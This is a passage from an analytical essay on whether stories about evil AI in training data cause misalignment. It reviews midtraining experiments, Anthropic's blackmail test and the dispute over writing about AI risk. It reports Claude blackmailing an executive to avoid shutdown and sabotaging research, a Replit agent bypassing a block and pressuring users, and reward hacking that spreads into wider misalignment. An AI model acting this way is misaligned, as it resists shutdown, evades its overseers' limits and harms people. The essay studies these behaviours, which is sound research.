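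The models that received the bad documents late are the best evidence for Turner's view. They scored well above chance on held-out questions, at 60% and 68%, and after identical post-training they were still nine or ten points worse than the baseline, so post-training does not always erase the effect. But concentrating the documents late in training is closer to the experiment by Hu and colleagues than to the web, where doom stories are scattered among everything else. In the more realistic scattered condition, the bad documents did no lasting harm.

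Even without any added documents, the filtered model made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline. But the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and removed nearly all discussion of AI, whether hostile, friendly or technical, along with sinister non-human characters. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of doom stories from that of chatbot reviews or machine learning papers. A cleaner experiment would remove only the hostile portrayals.

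The baseline also had the strongest tendency of all the models to favour whichever option came first. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, so this bias doesn't favour either answer, but it pulls a model's score towards 50%. Some of the gap between 45% and 31% may therefore reflect the order bias. After post-training, the gap on held-out questions was only four points.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. Their models perform about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and choosing option A is very different from carrying out a deception. They trained only one model on each mix, at about $35,000 a model, so the error margins cover differences in the wording of prompts but not chance variation between training runs. They also left out reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens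 whatever worked. Leading laboratories now rely heavily on this method.

### Whether post-training wins

That omission matters because of an objection from AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Critics had told the group that publishing the scenario might help cause the misalignment it described. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* gives the technical reply that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. It notes that Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained, and hardly at all like the Terminator. Claude even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most people writing on the internet don't share. When Claude goes wrong, for instance by flattering users, the cause is more often something that post-training rewarded.

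AI Futures Project expects the imbalance to grow. It cites a rough estimate that reasoning training would rise from 1–10% of computing power to half by 2026, though it admits it knows of no formal argument linking share of computing power to share of influence over values. It also relies on Hu and colleagues, who found an effect that mostly disappeared after ordinary post-training. This fairly describes their main results but omits their toy environment, where the documents still made a difference after post-training had apparently removed their effect.

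OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, is the closest thing to a larger replication. Researchers trained copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents from Tice and colleagues. They then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but left out safety training, which could have hidden the effect.

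On the original two-choice questions, the copy with good documents still did better, but by less than in the smaller models. In conversation the two copies mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a third model that had neither set. On longer tasks where the models acted as agents, all three had similar average scores. The copy with bad documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, although the copy with good ones did better on a blackmail test. OpenAI suggests that both sets made alignment more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behaved. If so, this counts against the idea that the model was picking up a villain's character, since that should have made it behave worse.

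*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) also supports the objection. The study used models of up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the process with 164 of the examples changed to favour the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

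Baines and colleagues also tried replacing the worked examples with reinforcement learning, on a different model. With worked examples, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points, but with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning they raised it by only 8. None of this involved hostile AIs, and most of the results come from single runs. Still, if 164 examples can override 190 million tokens about a charter, old films about robots would probably be no harder to override. Post-training can also change behavior in situations it doesn't cover. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including ones outside the training domains.

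The case for persistence is stronger where pretraining affects what a model learns from post-training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values because they had trained on different documents beforehand. Something similar may explain a result in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), where models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways. Adding a line to the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, although the models still cheated more than 99% of the time. The researchers argue that pretraining text associates cheating with bad character, so a model that learns to cheat takes on the rest of that character.

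If that explanation is right, human writing plays a large role even in misbehaviour that begins with rewards, but the evidence for it is mixed. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues also eliminated the wider misalignment by training on documents that broke the association. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that a similar attempt failed on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour.

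Researchers also disagree about when in training such text matters most. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added short first-person moral reflections to training text, either from the very beginning or only at the end. On unfamiliar dilemmas for AIs, starting early gave an advantage of about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points in one with 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text. This is in tension with the strong effects that Tice and colleagues found from text added late in training, and it may mean that early text matters more as training grows. But Minder's team used only worked examples in post-training, so they did not test whether the advantage lasts through reinforcement learning.

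Perhaps the best reply to the post by AI Futures Project came from a reader, who commented that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining when it meets a situation unlike anything in post-training. Average behaviour in chat would then be poor evidence about rare and dangerous cases. After standard alignment training, the models that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied behaved safely in chat but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. However, their misalignment came from being rewarded for cheating, not from stories. OpenAI looked for a difference on agentic tasks after training on stories and found none on average. It tested only one model and one set of documents, but there is little direct evidence so far that models fall back on pretraining characters in this way.

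### Power-seeking without a story

A model trained on data with no stories about AI might still seek power, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays switched on, controls more resources and prevents others from changing its goal. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks could teach a model to seek power, since it strengthens whatever behavior gets past an obstacle.

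AI Futures Project describes a coding agent from Replit that edited a file after the company told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block, then tried to talk users into making the edit for it. This behavior looks much more like the result of training that rewards finishing tasks than like something copied from a film, although one anecdote can't establish which stage of training caused it.

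Marks and colleagues accept that goal-directed behaviour can arise without characters. Networks that started from random numbers have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level without any human games to learn from. But those systems never had a chance to resist shutdown, so they are evidence that a network can pursue a goal without stories, but not that it will seek power over people. Owain Evans, who studies how models generalise from their training, takes a middle position. According to Qureshi, he guesses that current models produce most of their sophisticated behaviour through personas, but that reward hacking may come from a drive for reward that the assistant persona has not fully absorbed.

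The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests what would happen without stories about AI. The model trained on almost no text about AI still made misaligned choices on 31% of the matching questions and 22% of the held-out ones, though some of these were probably guesses. The filter also left in everything people have written about other people, including those who lie to keep their jobs or grab power when they can, so the model had plenty of motives to imitate. Stories about AI are therefore probably not necessary for misalignment, though they may affect how often it happens and what form it takes. For example, the paperclips came from a story, but the Replit agent could have produced its script without one. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to put a model like the filtered one through heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks and then try to switch it off.

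## Writing good AI characters into training data, and the dispute over silence

Stories about kind AIs should be able to improve a language model if stories about hostile ones can make it worse. Aaron Silverbook estimated the cost of supplying such stories in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, a funding proposal. He guessed that a typical training corpus includes about a billion words of fiction about AI and that the AI misbehaves in roughly 70% of it, which leaves 300 million words about good AIs. A model could write a 100,000-word novel for a few dollars, so he thought $7,000 might double the supply. But he also wrote that any strategy that depends on the internet being nice is "already doomed". The blogger Scott Alexander's grants programme gave him $5,000.

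Left accelerationists had also wanted better fictions, but theirs could work only if a mass of people acted on them, whereas a willing developer could put Silverbook's into effect by training a model on them.

### Novels and angels

The project, which Silverbook named Hyperstition, began with 5,000 AI-written novels that retell old plots with a kind AI companion added. *Silicon Morality Plays*, his first progress report, describes a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the companion "doesn't turn evil in the third act". Silverbook borrowed the plots because models that invented their own didn't stop when they should. About 2,000 outlines came from chatbots' summaries of popular out-of-copyright fiction, and the other 3,000 from a collection of plot summaries.

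His second corpus tested a suggestion from Alex Turner. The word "AI" already has sinister associations, so instead of trying to outweigh them, a developer could invent a being that has none, fill the training text with stories of its goodness, and then tell the model that it is one of these beings. Silverbook first chose an obscure symbol as the name, but changed it to "XXF" after a reader pointed out that an online subculture already used the symbol. *Special Persona Training*, his second report, describes 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each. The angel-like XXFs appear as advisers, village elders and members of households, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. Each story illustrates three principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to think and behave. Some principles were awkward to dramatise. For example, a story about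 opposing racism seemed to need a very racist villain, and Silverbook was trying to keep such characters out of the stories.

Tice and colleagues tested both corpora in midtraining, using 5,219 of the AI-companion stories (881 million tokens) for one model and 28,872 of the XXF stories (346 million tokens) for another. Neither worked nearly as well as the article-like documents in their main experiment. The only encouraging result was that the model with XXF stories made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline when the prompt identified it as one of the beings. Silverbook called the results "mildly positive", but that may be generous. The stories may have contributed very little, because the researchers had also filtered text about AI out of this model's training data, which had reduced misaligned choices by itself in the main experiment.

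Tice and colleagues suggest that the stories may have failed partly because they spend most of their words on plot and scenery, whereas the team's own documents closely matched the situations in the test. The models may also have been too small to apply a lesson from a story about a raft on the Mississippi to a situation in which an AI designs its successor. Silverbook became more pessimistic about fiction as a method. He proposed trying something as repetitive as CocoMelon, a cartoon for toddlers, and he worried that telling a deployed model it was an angel would only confuse it.

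### The blackmail test

Anthropic has had better results with stories, as measured on a blackmail test. In 2025 the company gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email system at an invented firm, Summit Bridge. Palat recounts in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that the emails showed the model would soon be shut down and that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible, was having an affair. Claude often threatened to expose him, in up to 96% of trials in some versions of the test. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

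The scenario is contrived, partly on purpose. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", and to get results vivid enough to make the risk feel real to people who had never thought about it.

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to explain the behaviour. They considered three hypotheses:

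1. The post-training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded this sort of behaviour.
2. Training for other abilities, such as coding, had generalised badly.
3. Safety training had gaps, and in those gaps Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, but the blackmail test gave the model tools and left it to act alone. In their view, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued the story by behaving as it expected an AI character to behave.

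Their most suggestive evidence comes from a related test in which the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Post-training had apparently taught the model to behave better as Claude than as other characters. It still misbehaved quite often as Claude, though, so the name explains only part of the problem.

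The evidence against the other two hypotheses is more uneven. When the researchers ran a scaled-down version of their usual safety training on a smaller model, misalignment fell slightly and then levelled off. If that training had rewarded blackmail, misalignment should have risen. But the run focused on data meant to make the model safer, so it provides little evidence about whether training on coding and other tasks was responsible.

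### Stories against explained advice

To test the third hypothesis, Kutasov and colleagues tried changing what the model expected of AIs in general. They generated stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, none of them specifically about blackmail. They then trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by brief ordinary chat training. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one not trained on the stories.

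Later stories described the AI's inner life as well as its actions. They showed it setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, on the theory that a model learns about characters largely from human psychology. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to documents about the constitution cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

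It is unclear why fiction worked here and failed for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic used larger models, and its biggest improvement came from mixing stories with documents that describe Claude directly. The tests also differed, and a model that treats the blackmail scenario as a story may well be easier to influence with stories than one choosing between options A and B, though nobody has tested this explanation.

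The researchers also tried training Claude on situations like those in the tests. About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When they regenerated the answers so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

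They then matched that result with a dataset 28 times smaller, made up of 3 million tokens of conversations in which a human faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval, and Claude explains what to weigh and why people at the company should make the decision. The quality of the explanation mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

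The advice also carried over better to new situations. The model trained on it did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, where training on imitations of the test had barely helped. Comparing the final percentages can't show whether advice works better than stories, because the 65% and 22% starting points come from different experiments and measures. Kutasov and colleagues recommend using both.

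They also found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning. This only partly answers the objection that post-training overwhelms whatever a model learned before, because their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on close imitations of the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Later models' pretraining data may also include descriptions of the test, which is why Kutasov and colleagues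 ran their experiments on models pretrained before the test was published.

### Did evil AI stories cause the blackmail?

Anthropic made a stronger claim when it announced the work in a post on X in May 2026. It said it believed the blackmail originated in "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Journalists repeated the claim in headlines, including Leistner (2026) in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Maybe me too’*, reported that Elon Musk replied "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then added "Maybe me too".

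The study reasonably supports the idea that Claude fell back on its pretraining where safety training had gaps. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude most likely learned its expectations from science fiction, but they did not test whether Claude fell back on text about evil AIs or on something else in pretraining. They never removed hostile portrayals of AI from a model's training text to see whether the blackmail stopped.

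The success of good stories also does not show that bad ones caused the misalignment, because good examples evidently help even when there is hardly any bad text about AI to outweigh. When Tice and colleagues added their good documents to training data that contained almost nothing else about AI, the model's misaligned choices fell from 31% to 4%.

*Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a critical post on LessWrong, makes a similar objection, and its author offers two rival explanations in the comments. Claude may have drawn on stories about human blackmailers and cast itself as a disgruntled employee, in a plot where the affair's only purpose was to provide blackmail material. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power, and blackmail looked like a way to gain some. A large number of good stories could have overwhelmed either tendency. The name experiment doesn't rule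 out the first explanation, because a model that stops playing Claude could start playing a ruthless employee as easily as a ruthless computer.

One commenter replied that the post had confused the cause of the blackmail with the cure. If explained advice works better than stories, that is evidence about how to fix the behaviour but reveals very little about where it came from. This is a fair point, and the post's author softened an overstated opening line. The same commenter called the evidence useful but inconclusive, and agreed that the study hadn't shown stories about misaligned AIs to be the cause. Others thought the critic was making too much of a speculative remark in a follow-up message. Anthropic did add to the confusion, though, because its short public post contained little evidence about the cause and it linked to the full study only at the end of its thread.

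A deeper disagreement concerned future systems. The critic argued that a superhuman AI wouldn't need stories to discover that power is useful, any more than a skilled programmer needs a story to see that editing a test will make it pass. A commenter answered that intelligence doesn't determine what an AI wants, and that training text could still influence this. The critic saw a little merit in that argument but doubted that a good persona would hold, since models can play millions of characters and users regularly talk them out of their assigned one. One result from Kutasov and colleagues supports that doubt, since even Opus 4.5 answers somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

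### Is deliberate training still hyperstition?

The critic also suggested that deliberately training a model to be good is "not quite hyperstition". That is right if the word covers only accidental effects, but the CCRU wanted to make hyperstitions on purpose. Silverbook even came close to positive unbelief when he wrote of the XXF stories, "I don't really expect this to work".

A better test is whether the text describes something that becomes true because of the description. Stories about a kind AI that make a real one kinder pass easily. So do many of Anthropic's constitution documents, which present Claude as already having a character that the training is supposed to give it. The advice conversations fit less well because they give the model good answers to imitate without describing how AIs behave. If they count as hyperstition, so does nearly all post-training, and the word is no longer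 useful.

### Should people stop writing about AI danger?

If stories about dangerous AI do harm, perhaps people should write fewer of them. People sometimes blame Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for this suggestion. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he urged readers to avoid "doomerism", which he called "a false and self-fulfilling belief". In context, he meant the belief that doom is inevitable, and his wider complaint was about people who think of AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Like the rumour about Merton's bank, such a belief could come true by the human route, through what people do, for instance if everyone careful gave up working on AI.

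Amodei's essay is itself a warning about AI, roughly 22,000 words long, so he was not asking for silence. Leistner notes that it discusses AI-powered surveillance and totalitarian control. It also suggests that science fiction about rebellious AIs could lead models to rebel, which helps explain why readers connected the two ideas.

AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 scenario had drawn the same complaint, gives several practical reasons to keep writing. One is that any single text is such a small part of the training data that its effect on models will be tiny compared with the good it can do by making people think. This works for one essay, but every contributor to a genre could say the same, and the effects of their texts could add up. The group admits an exception for its own scenario: if the forecast proved very accurate, a future AI might identify with the one in the story. It also cites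 an expert's view that text about a specific, named model is more worrying than text about AIs in general, which would make Anthropic's widely publicised report of Claude committing blackmail riskier than *The Terminator*.

Its second reply is that developers can leave misalignment scenarios out of their training data or mark them, which is far more practical than asking everyone to keep quiet about them. The LessWrong critic would weakly support removing stories about psychotic AIs but not serious arguments about why an AI might seek power, because a model could learn the same lesson from the Spanish conquest of the Americas, and one with internet access would find the missing material anyway.

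Tice and colleagues also doubt that removing everything is wise. Their documents about well-behaved AIs often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. A model can't learn to do this from text that never mentions the harmful option. They would still consider filtering some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when someone is watching.

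AI Futures Project also argues that self-fulfilling misalignment would be good news if it were real, because developers could then produce the opposite effect with a million stories about well-behaved AIs. Later experiments partly support this. Documents about well-behaved AIs have had large effects, but Silverbook's thousands of novels did not, and Anthropic says its own methods are not enough alone. Finally, the group argues that nobody should rely on such details when switching on a superintelligence. It compares this to sitting in a self-driving car that takes its destination from the sum of all human writing, and begging people never to mention Death Valley.

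Silence about AI danger would also have left Tice and colleagues with much less to work from. They relied on writing about such danger, such as descriptions of how an AI might betray its developers, for their test questions, and so for the good documents that matched them. One of the paper's authors, replying to the LessWrong post, said that the paper does not advocate self-censorship and that adding good text had worked far better than filtering. Twitter users had mocked people who write about AI risk over that paper too, and the author doubted that a clearer disclaimer would have stopped them.

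The critic worries most that blaming stories puts pressure on people to keep quiet and shifts responsibility away from the companies. Most of the writers had no idea that anyone would train an AI on their work, while the developer chooses the data and decides whether to release the result. Vermes makes the same complaint in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, saying that avoiding this kind of trap is Anthropic's job. Anthropic did not tell anyone to stop writing, and its study is about changing its own training. But the critic notes that the company did not try to correct the people who read its statement as an accusation. Even a commenter who defended the research thought that if the threat is real, the laboratories are responsible for filtering their data. Another commenter suggested that if writing a test for a bug could sometimes create the bug, programmers would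 look for the link and break it rather than give up testing.
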